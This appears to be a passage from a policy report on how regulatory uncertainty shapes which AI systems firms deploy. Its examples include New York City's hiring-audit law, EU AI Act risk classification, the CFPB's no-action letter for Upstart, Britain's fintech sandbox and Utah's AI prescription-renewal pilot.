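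The rule doesn't ban all indemnities. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $1 million, and the court puts 70% of the fault on the employer, which chose the cut-off score, and 30% on the software's provider. The provider can't agree to pay the employer's $700,000, but the rule doesn't obviously prevent it from promising to cover losses its own product caused. If each side pays only for its own fault, an employer also has less reason to care how rich its provider is.

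The division of duties between providers and deployers can also favour established products. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system does most of the testing and documentation, while the deployer mainly has to follow the instructions, keep records and have people oversee the system. A deployer that substantially modifies the system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties. A hospital may therefore leave a large supplier's product unchanged, even if adapting it would make it more accurate for the hospital's patients.

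### Reasons to choose someone else

Depending on one supplier is also a risk, as US agencies learned when the government told them to stop using Anthropic's models. A firm can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. The supplier then can't withdraw or change the model, and the firm can keep testing the same version for years. But the firm has to document and test the system itself, and open-weight licenses usually offer no indemnity. Firms that worry more about liability than about losing access to a model therefore have reason to choose a supplier that will share the liability.

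Buyers can also use several suppliers. Before the GDPR, websites had an average of 4.4 advertising suppliers, so they could easily drop one. Johnson and colleagues found that by the end of 2018, sites had restored only a third of the links they broke that year. Most of the recovery came from sites connecting to suppliers already in the market that they hadn't used before. Concentration probably faded partly because switching was so easy. A hospital that has connected a diagnostic system to its patient records can't switch so easily, so a shift towards large suppliers could last much longer in medical AI.

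New rules also create work for specialists. The number of privacy compliance tools per website more than doubled by the end of 2018, though from a very low base. In Peukert and colleagues' data, the firms that gained the most market share included Google and three specialists in data security and consent. But not all specialists benefited. TrustArc was the leading privacy compliance supplier before the GDPR, yet whenever a site using TrustArc and another such tool kept only one, it dropped TrustArc. The category became 56% more concentrated.

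Chen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR also raised patent applications by technology companies by about 30%, though the increase was statistically significant only among small companies. In AI, specialists in industries with their own regulators may have a similar opportunity. Holland & Knight note that Colorado's new law makes accommodations for medical devices under FDA regulation and for health care organizations, insurers and creditors. A hospital might then find it easier to choose a small company with an FDA-reviewed device than a large one with a general-purpose model.

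### Safer, or only easier to defend?

None of the GDPR studies compares the harm that large and small suppliers cause, so none shows that the large ones are safer. Cutting suppliers probably protected visitors' privacy, since Miller and colleagues found that the law was especially effective against trackers that collect and share personal data. But keeping the largest suppliers gave those companies a bigger share of the remaining data. One week after the law took effect, concentration had risen by 19% among suppliers that probably used personal data and by only 6% among the rest.

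Large suppliers did not always comply either. CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020 over cookies on their own websites, and Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022. The French newspaper site lefigaro.fr paid €50,000 for a similar violation. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large suppliers partly because regulators would pursue those companies first, which would protect the websites but not their visitors.

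Large suppliers can have stronger reasons to take care because, like the larger device makers in Rogers' study, they can't escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. But a contract that caps a supplier's liability at a year's fees weakens this incentive, and large suppliers have more power to insist on such a cap.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but not how often a particular model is wrong. Although it would help a compliance officer explain her choice, bank supervisors still expect a bank to understand a model it bought, and a hospital would still have to compare the model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes.

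## Do firms move to safer systems, or to systems that draw less scrutiny?

An employer unsure what the law will require may replace its software for ranking job applicants with a tool that makes fewer mistakes, or with one that only draws less scrutiny. Unclear rules could push firms towards safer systems, because a firm that doesn't know how strict a regulator will be has reason to test more than it needs to. They could also push firms towards less scrutinised systems, because choosing a system that a rule doesn't cover is often cheaper than complying with the rule.

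### What would separate the two explanations

| What to observe | If firms choose safer systems | If firms choose less scrutinised systems |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and harm | Fewer wrong refusals and missed diagnoses | No improvement, or no records |
| Testing before use | More tests, and firms repair the faults they find | Tests only where somebody will ask, and bad results stay private |
| Legal category | Changes when the system or its use changes | Changes while the system does the same work |
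| Tools that staff use without approval | Rare, or the firm reviews them | Common, while the official list of systems stays short |

The most direct way to test whether firms move to safer systems is to compare the systems' errors and harm, but these are the hardest things to observe. An employer comparing hiring tools, for example, would have to know how many good applicants each one turned away. A system's legal category is much easier to observe, so most of the evidence is about that. A change of category without a change in function can reveal that a firm is avoiding scrutiny, but it can't show that any system became safer. Researchers are therefore more likely to find avoidance than caution, even if both are common.

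### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, postponed its start twice, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must pay an independent auditor to test it for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

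The auditor calculates an impact ratio. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

The law requires little, but its scope is unclear. Under the agency's rules, it covers software only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose an employer scores applicants out of 100, with 40% of the weight on the software's score, 35% on a recruiter's and 25% on a written test. The law covers this software, but would no longer do so if the employer swapped the first two weights. An applicant who gets 50 from the software and 70 on the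 other two scores 62 under the old weights and 63 under the new ones. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 65, she gets no interview in either case.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the law provides no formal way to challenge their decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered".

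For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Eleven employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers reject the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit or notice may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit and kept it private. It may also have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or sent its notices by email. If 5% of the 391 employers used covered tools, about nine in ten of those had posted an audit, but if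 half did, only 9% had. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can count the firms that comply but not the firms that don't.

The sample consisted mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff. The law was also only a few months old, but the number of public audit reports grew slowly afterwards. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the reports they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44.

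### What the employers said and what they posted

The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, since many firms hire without such software. One firm replied that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. It was being cautious about the law, which may or may not have helped the city's applicants, since their applications then went to human reviewers, whom nobody audits for bias. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

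The audits that employers posted were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer in the New York sample published a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and later took it down.

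The law was meant to expose faults like the one cited in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), where a tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". An employer that finds such a fault and posts the evidence may be inviting a discrimination suit, because neither the city nor the federal government protects firms that publish bad results. Its lawyers may well advise it not to publish them. The researchers say they can't prove that this is why the posted figures look so good, and errors in the audits could also explain part of it. Employers left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small a share of the data.

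Later official reviews found problems even among employers that had posted audits. The New York State Comptroller audited the city agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness because it relies on agencies to report the tools they use, according to a 2026 state audit covered by City & State (2026).

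Enforcement has since become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an enforcement agency with a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. An employer that decided in 2023 that its tool was out of scope did so when almost nobody was checking, and now has to consider whether an investigator would agree. If many more employers post audits in 2027 without having bought new software, the law probably applied to them all along.

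### Hide, relabel or repair

Suppose an employer's private audit shows a ratio of 0.7. If it posts the result, it faces an extra 10% chance of a $2 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $200,000. Repairing the software would cost $150,000 and make posting harmless. Changing the weights so that the law no longer covers the software would cost $20,000 in legal advice. If the employer doesn't post the result, a single violation could bring fines of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, so the expected cost is the fine multiplied by the chance that the city acts.

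| Chance that the city fines a silent employer | Expected cost of silence | Cheapest choice if new weights take the tool out of scope | Cheapest choice if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,950 | Say nothing | Say nothing |
| 10% | $54,750 | Change the weights | Say nothing |
| 40% | $219,000 | Change the weights | Repair the tool |

Applicants get a better tool in only one of the six cases, because this employer repairs the software only when it expects an inspection and can't avoid the law by relabelling it. Tougher enforcement alone moves the employer from silence to relabelling, and a tighter definition alone leaves it silent.

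The figures are invented, and a real employer might repair a biased tool because it wants to hire good people. The maximum penalty is also uncertain, because the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. An employer that counted per applicant would expect a much larger possible penalty, and might repair the tool even if the chance of inspection were far lower. As in the standard-of-care model, vagueness about a penalty can make firms more careful if the worst plausible reading is bad enough.

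### How the EU sorts systems, and how a provider can opt out

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by their intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo an outside assessment under EU safety law. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit, policing and the courts.

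A provider can exempt a system on that list if the system poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions. The first is that it performs a narrow procedural task, and the law firm Freshfields gives the examples of turning free text into structured data and sorting documents. The others are that it improves work a person has already finished, that it detects departures from past decision patterns without replacing human judgment, and that it does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never be exempted. A tool that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a spreadsheet could qualify, but one that ranks the candidates could not.

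The provider makes this judgment itself, as employers do in New York, but it must leave more of a record by documenting its assessment and entering the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the database entry for exempted systems, but the Council and the Parliament restored it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The final amendment only shortens what providers must enter, according to the European Parliament's summary. Researchers may therefore be able to count the providers that claim the exemption, which nobody can do in New York, but they couldn't tell from a count how many of the claims are honest.

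### What start-ups and investors expected in 2022

When the Act was still a draft, some companies couldn't tell which risk category they were in. In the 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups, about a third expected to be high-risk and another 15%, or about 17 companies, were unsure, according to the AI news site ActuIA.

Investors were already planning around the risk categories. Whittaker reports that 9 of 15 venture capital firms said they would focus on low-risk systems and 2 on high-risk ones. ActuIA gives the number of funds as seven, so the sample size is in doubt. It also reports that 40% of the funds said they needed to learn more about the categories. Some investors may therefore have planned to favour low-risk systems without knowing exactly which systems counted as low-risk.

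This is the clearest sign of people choosing by legal category, but it is a small one and shows only what people intended to do. Strict rules could explain it as well as uncertainty about them could. Half the start-ups expected compliance to cost between €160,000 and €330,000, and half didn't know whether they could afford it. AI associations ran the survey and used it to argue for a narrower definition of high risk.

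Even if the investors did as they said, the effect on safety would be unclear. Employers would still hire if funding moved from hiring software to marketing software, and they might keep using an older ranking tool that a better-funded competitor would have replaced.

### What the Commission's guidance settles

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on May 19, more than three months after the February 2 deadline. The delay helped speed up the postponement of the high-risk duties, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation closed on July 23, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

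The draft rules out several of the easier ways to avoid high-risk classification. A provider can't make a listed system low-risk by requiring a person to approve its output, because the approval doesn't change the system's purpose. Swapping the weights, which took the New York employer's software outside the city's law, wouldn't change the classification either. The European Commission also treats several linked AI components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into four harmless-looking modules, and the same applies to AI agents that work together.

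A disclaimer alone doesn't keep a system from being classified as high-risk. If a provider's terms of service exclude hiring but its advertisements show a recruiter using the product, the system is still high-risk. A general-purpose system that the provider presents as good for almost anything is also high-risk, unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials.

Other parts of the draft are also unclear. An exempt component must be "genuinely separable" from the rest of the system, and two engineers could disagree about whether a module that summarizes CVs is separable from one that ranks them. The draft also relies on the concept of materially influencing a decision, which Colorado's officials were still trying to define this autumn. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects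 national authorities to follow the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them is taking a risk.

### Reasons to stay in the lower category

Uncertainty gives a provider another reason to claim the exemption. A provider that accepts high-risk status will have to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and the safest way is to follow official technical standards, which carry a presumption of compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had published only one of these, on quality management, and had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. High-risk providers therefore don't yet know which tests will be enough, and a provider can avoid that problem by claiming the exemption.

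*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union amendment that postponed the duties, also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that only improves efficiency, convenience or performance no longer counts. Some products therefore left the high-risk category in July without any change to their code. The new definition is clearer, and most of the systems it removes are probably harmless. But the provider states the intended purpose, and some software could be described either way. For example, a program that predicts when a machine needs maintenance saves money, but it may also prevent a breakdown that would injure someone.

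The rule for existing systems protects firms from having to rebuild products overnight, but it also gives providers a reason to leave mediocre systems alone. The high-risk duties apply to a system that was already on the market when they began only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider that finds a serious fault in an old hiring tool in 2028 might have to redesign it, and the redesign could trigger all the duties at once, whereas a small patch would not.

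### Why a low category is not a low risk

A simple agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts text, by the test the OCC gives its bank examiners. Suppose a retailer uses a simple agent to pay 10,000 refunds a month, and it gets 1% wrong at an average cost of $80, for a total loss of $8,000. The retailer also uses an advanced language model to draft 10,000 letters a month. The model makes mistakes in 10% of them, but staff catch 95% of those, and the remaining 50 cost $20 each to fix, or $1,000 in total. The agent makes a tenth as many mistakes but costs the retailer eight times as much because nobody checks its refunds before they are paid.

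The EU AI Act doesn't list either use as high-risk. If the refund agent only follows rules that a programmer wrote, it may not count as AI, because the Act's definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The language model clearly does count. A firm that chose between the two by legal category would worry more about the letters.

Under the Commission's draft, software that scores an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk, while software that scores companies from their accounts is not, as long as it doesn't evaluate anyone's personal finances. Legislators drew this line because the Act is meant to protect people's rights and companies can usually afford advice. But wrongly refusing a company a loan could close it and put fifty people out of work. A bank could therefore move its newest and least tested model from personal loans to business loans, tell its board that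 it had reduced its high-risk AI, and cause more harm.

The categories give some indication of harm, since a tool that only reformats documents will usually do less damage than one that ranks people. But harm also depends on how often a system acts, who checks it and whether anyone can undo its mistakes, and a firm can change all of those without changing the system's category.

### Work that moves to unapproved tools

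When a firm delays an official AI system while the rules are unsettled, its staff may still use AI on their own. A recruiter with 200 CVs to read can paste them into a free chatbot on her phone. Nobody audits the chatbot for bias, tells the applicants about it or records its advice. If her employer doesn't know about this, it can sincerely tell a researcher that it uses no automated hiring tools.

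The best evidence that people turn to workarounds when official access closes is still the rise in their use after Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT. This evidence is indirect, because in Italy a government closed off the service, whereas here an employer would be slow to approve one. Such delays do happen, as at the US Energy Department, but it is unclear what staff there used instead.

Even a good survey of unapproved use wouldn't show that unclear rules cause it, because employees also use their own tools when the approved one is worse or when nobody has told them not to. A researcher would have to compare firms that approved a tool promptly with similar firms that held back because of a pending law, and survey staff in both groups anonymously about which tools they use for which tasks. If unapproved use were equally common in both groups, the delay would not be the cause.

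Unapproved use can also leave the employer worse off legally. Under the AI Act, a deployer that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, according to the European Commission's draft. If a company puts off buying a hiring tool until the law is clearer, and its recruiters rank candidates with a chatbot in the meantime, it might therefore owe the testing and documentation that the tool's supplier would have handled. It is unclear whether a few employees acting on their own could trigger this, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the question.

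### Caution, avoidance or neglect?

Firms seem most likely to act cautiously where penalties are large and inspections are regular, as they are for banks and for the device makers that introduced safer products during and after major lawsuits. In New York, the 18 employers that posted audits became at least slightly more open. But posting an audit because the results were good doesn't make the software safer, and none of the New York studies measured whether employers turned away fewer qualified people.

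Avoiding scrutiny takes effort, because somebody has to reword a manual, change a weight or write a legal opinion. Avoidance is easiest to see among US federal agencies, which have to publish their labels. One office marked a tool as high-impact, while another did not mark a similar tool that way. In New York, 23 employers said the law didn't apply to them, which fits avoidance and honest reporting equally well. Firms that had an answer ready were probably more likely to reply.

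Neglect is the better explanation for most of the silence from New York employers up to 2025, because it required no effort. The agency waited for complaints, most of the test calls were misrouted, and its reviewers missed problems in audits that were already public. Employers that knew this had no need to pay a lawyer to relabel their tools, so they behaved the same way as employers that had never heard of the law. German firms whose privacy policies stayed hard to read and US agencies that left their safeguard entries blank fit the same pattern.

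Avoidance probably matters more for providers in the EU, who have to describe a system's purpose, document any exemption and register it. A provider that wants to escape the duties therefore has to argue that they don't apply. If avoidance does matter more for these providers, better inspection would first turn some neglect into avoidance, as in the middle row of the employer's table.

Investigators will be able to tell avoidance from neglect better than researchers have. A firm that avoided a rule will have a written explanation of why its tool is exempt, probably dated close to the law's start, while a firm that neglected the rule will have none. The New York agency has agreed to interview employers and to ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration would also show whether a tool that changed category in 2023 still ranks applicants in the same order.

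## How can regulators reduce uncertainty, and does it change what firms deploy?

Regulators have several ways to make rules clearer, and the best-studied ones speed up approvals or help young firms raise money. Nobody has shown that they lead firms to choose safer systems. Each instrument resolves only part of a firm's uncertainty about whether a rule applies, when it starts, what it requires or how regulators will enforce it.

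| Instrument | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | What a rule requires and often whether it applies | Whether courts will agree and whether the regulator will change its mind |
| Technical standards | Which tests are enough | Whether the rule covers a given system |
| Safe harbour | How a firm that takes listed steps will be treated | Whether the firm's steps were good enough |
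| No-action letter | Whether one agency will act against one product | What states, courts and other agencies will do |
| Supervised trial | Which rules apply to participants during the trial | What applies afterwards |
| Postponement | That nothing is due yet | The content of the rule, and often the new date |
| One national law | Which of many laws applies | What that law requires, if its text is vague |

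### Guidance, standards and safe harbours

Guidance has the clearest record. After the FDA explained what applications should contain, approvals of later medical devices became about 40% faster. But guidance usually isn't binding, and a regulator can withdraw it quickly.

A technical standard turns a general duty into tests that a company can run. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels in the EU. Legislators write broad duties, standards and Commission acts translate them for particular technologies, and engineers turn the result into software tests. Most of the middle level is still missing, so a small company that sells software for assessing job candidates has to decide for itself how much accuracy is enough. A good standard could make its product safer, but a weak one would legally protect a company that relied on a poor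 test. Large companies can afford to send more people to the committees that write standards, and may favour tests that are cheap to run.

A safe harbour protects a firm from penalties or lawsuits if it takes specified steps. Its effect on safety probably depends on which firms it protects. When Congress shielded companies that only supplied materials for medical implants, and had little control over the finished product, patenting of implants recovered after several years. But Rogers found that serious harm became rarer among some devices after their makers lost a legal defense that FDA clearance had given them. A safe harbour for the provider of a diagnostic system is therefore riskier than one for a company that only rents it computing power.

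A safe harbour could also help with New York's hiring law, which gives employers a reason to hide bad audits. In the earlier example, posting an impact ratio of 0.7 exposed an employer to $200,000 in expected legal costs. If legislators barred lawsuits based on posted audits, the employer would post the result, because that would be cheaper than staying silent or relabelling the tool. But it would have no new reason to spend $150,000 on repairs. Legislators could protect only employers that fix the fault within six months, but then staying silent would again be cheaper unless the city inspected often.

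### A no-action letter for an AI lender

A no-action letter is a regulator's written promise not to act against a firm over a particular product. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave one to Upstart in September 2017 and another in November 2020. Upstart's model uses information beyond credit history, such as education, to assess borrowers for banks. The CFPB promised not to bring discrimination cases over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

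In Upstart's own simulations, its model approved 27% more applications than a traditional model and offered average interest rates 16% lower, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB gives boost to use of alternative data and machine learning* (2019). Access to credit grew in every race, ethnicity and sex group tested. Nonprofit groups later objected to the use of education data, and Upstart agreed to an independent monitor, who found "statistically and practically significant" gaps in approvals for Black applicants.

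Both findings can be true. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants, and a new one approves 50% and 32%. More people in both groups get loans, but the gap grows from 15 percentage points to 18. The no-action letter had not settled how to judge whether the model complied with the law. The monitor and Upstart couldn't agree on this either, and the monitor ended the arrangement.

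In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add many new variables to its model. Its no-action letter required notice of such changes, and the agency wanted time to study them. Upstart asked to end the letter instead, and the CFPB did so in June, which left the company free to change the model without the agency's review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) notes that the agency also worried that the public could misread the letter. A letter tied to one version of a model is of little use to a firm that updates its model often. It can also discourage improvements, because the firm has to choose between improving the model and keeping the letter's protection.

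The CFPB later concluded in its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) that Upstart's letter had distorted competition. According to the statement, other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving its letter, and outsiders seem to have read the letter as an endorsement. Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021. Upstart might have grown as fast without the letter, and the agency's leaders were explaining why they had abandoned their predecessors' policy.

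The 2025 policy offered letters again on stricter terms. The CFPB would no longer give a letter to only one firm on a topic, firms could not advertise their letters, and each letter would expire after two years. The agency pointed out that no letter can bind a state or a private plaintiff. Borrowers could still sue a lender that had a letter, and they would have five years to do so.

The policy lasted about four months. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB reboots policy statements for no-action letters and compliance assistance sandbox approvals* (2025) warned that new leaders could rescind it immediately. By May 2025 the CFPB had withdrawn it, along with other documents, pending review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

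### Britain's trials for financial start-ups

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first, and more than 50 countries have followed. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the British sandbox helped firms raise capital.

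The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants in five groups between November 2016 and July 2019. Each firm got a case officer who explained the rules and helped design a test of about six months. The economists followed 56 of the smaller firms from 2014 to mid-2019 and compared those that had already entered with those that would enter later. All these firms eventually got in, so the comparison avoids the most obvious selection problem, that the FCA picks promising firms.

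In the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, than firms still waiting to enter. Their chance of raising money in any quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The second result is easier to interpret because firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and the estimated percentage change in the amount raised depends on how economists treat those zeros. However, Cornelli and colleagues report similar results with other methods.

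Some of the gain seems to come from reducing uncertainty about the rules. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, as one would expect if the case officer's advice was part of the benefit. Small and young firms gained more, as did firms raising money from foreign or first-time investors, who know least about British start-ups. But the FCA's acceptance may also work as a stamp of approval, and firms need money to expand once they have permission to sell.

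The survival figures are weaker evidence. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in 2022, compared with 60% of similar firms that never entered. The economists matched 54 sandbox firms to 158 others by age, location, industry and a few other traits, but the FCA had also judged the sandbox firms' ideas and test plans, so those firms may have been stronger from the start. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected firms, so outside researchers cannot compare firms that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports benefits that reach beyond the participants. If outside firms gained too, comparing them with participants would understate the sandbox's effect.

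Neither study reports whether customers were harmed less. The sandbox covered financial products in general, so its results are only indirect evidence about AI.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements for a supervised trial, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The main obstacle was therefore a strict rule, which Utah relaxed for one company at a time.

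The first of these prescription pilots was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division promised that for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, it would not penalise the company for the AI's renewals. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports that include how often physicians agree with the AI. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

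Physician oversight of Utah's AI prescription renewals loosens in three phases, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If the results are good, physicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them in the second phase, and check only a random sample in the third. In every phase, the AI must pass difficult cases to a physician. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

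In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement late (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal.

In early data, physicians agreed with the AI in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second review, according to Yesil (2026) in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*. Yesil, a physician, warns that agreement does not prove safety. A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, and both the reviewer and the AI may miss a problem that appears months later. The sample is also too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 250 renewals causes serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the state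 would need about 3,000 renewals without serious harm.

The patients aren't typical either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias in users". People who renew online may be healthier, or may be people who can't get an appointment. The list of about 190 drugs also leaves out controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine lab tests, so a good record wouldn't show that the AI could handle those.

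The state has still learned from the pilot. By May the office had proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding screening questions before each refill of three drugs that prevent blood clots. The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. If Doctronic accepts, it will have a stronger financial reason to avoid errors.

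In October Utah added three pilots, covering prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The pilots have outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which should make their results more credible than a company's own reports.

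Utah clearly changed what companies deploy, but it gave them less certainty than it claimed. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the department's head said that the state's AI office "provides the certainty necessary" for companies. The office can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, and the FDA could change its position. The pilot suits a company whose software works in other states or for other tasks. A clinic that rebuilt its whole refill process around the AI would take a larger risk.

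### Why postponement can prolong uncertainty

Postponing a law helps if legislators use the time to finish the guidance or standards that firms need, but it also gives firms reason to doubt the next deadline. Suppose a firm thinks it equally likely that its legislature misses 10% of its deadlines or 60% of them. It puts the chance of a delay at 35%. After one delay, the firm considers the 60% rate more likely and puts the chance of another delay at 53%. After two delays, it puts the chance at 59%.

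Doubt about whether a deadline will hold can stop a firm from preparing for it. Suppose compliance work costs 100 if done early and 160 if rushed at the deadline, and the legislature rewrites the duties whenever it moves the date. If the date moves, a firm that prepared early has to pay another 100, while a firm that waited pays 100 in total. With a 35% chance of delay, preparing early costs 135 on average and waiting costs 139, so the firm prepares. With a 53% chance, preparing early costs 153 and waiting costs 128, so the firm waits. If the legislature moved the date but kept the duties, preparing early would cost 100 either way, and the firm would still prepare.

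A delay that keeps the duties, as the EU's mostly did, should therefore do less damage than one that reopens them, as Colorado's did. But the EU also amended other parts of its Act, which Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see as a sign that the legal framework itself is uncertain.

### One national law in place of many

Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, review the research and favor stable national laws, with sandboxes as a supplement. They also argue that the Trump administration's order against state AI laws could create uncertainty, because striking down state laws without a national replacement would leave firms unsure what rules will follow. Their claim that uncertainty does far more damage than regulation itself goes further than the evidence supports, because most of the studies can't separate the two.

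A single law saves legal costs, but its effect on uncertainty depends on how firms build their systems. Suppose a firm does equal business in ten states, each with an independent 10% chance of changing its AI law in a given year. There is a 65% chance that at least one state changes its law, but each change affects only a tenth of the business. With one national law, there is a 10% chance of a change that affects the whole business. On average, 10% of the business is affected in both cases, but outcomes vary more under the national law.

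A firm that uses one system everywhere would prefer a single national law, but a firm that can switch a system off in one state might prefer separate state laws. With separate laws, a change in any state might force the first firm to rebuild its system. A single law can still be vague, as the GDPR was.

### Should regulators leave rules open for a time?

Slowing a technology's adoption may be justified when nobody yet knows what harm it can do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that may turn out to be harmful and that some sectors can't easily abandon once they adopt it. In their model, the best path is to adopt slowly at first and faster as time passes without a disaster. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. If possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason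 to adopt more slowly.

The main assumption is that society learns about the harm as time passes, regardless of how many firms use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that society discovers harms through use. That assumption generally favors faster adoption, especially if firms can reverse it.

Suppose a technology that everyone uses is worth 10 a year if it is safe but costs society 50 a year if it is harmful, and there is a 25% chance that it is harmful. Using it without knowing whether it is safe is therefore worth −5 a year on average. The example covers two years, and if people learn whether the technology is safe, they all do so after the first year.

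| Choice in the first year | Harms emerge with time | Harms emerge only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts | 7.5 | 0 |
| 5% adopt and can stop | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Everyone adopts and can stop | 2.5 | 2.5 |
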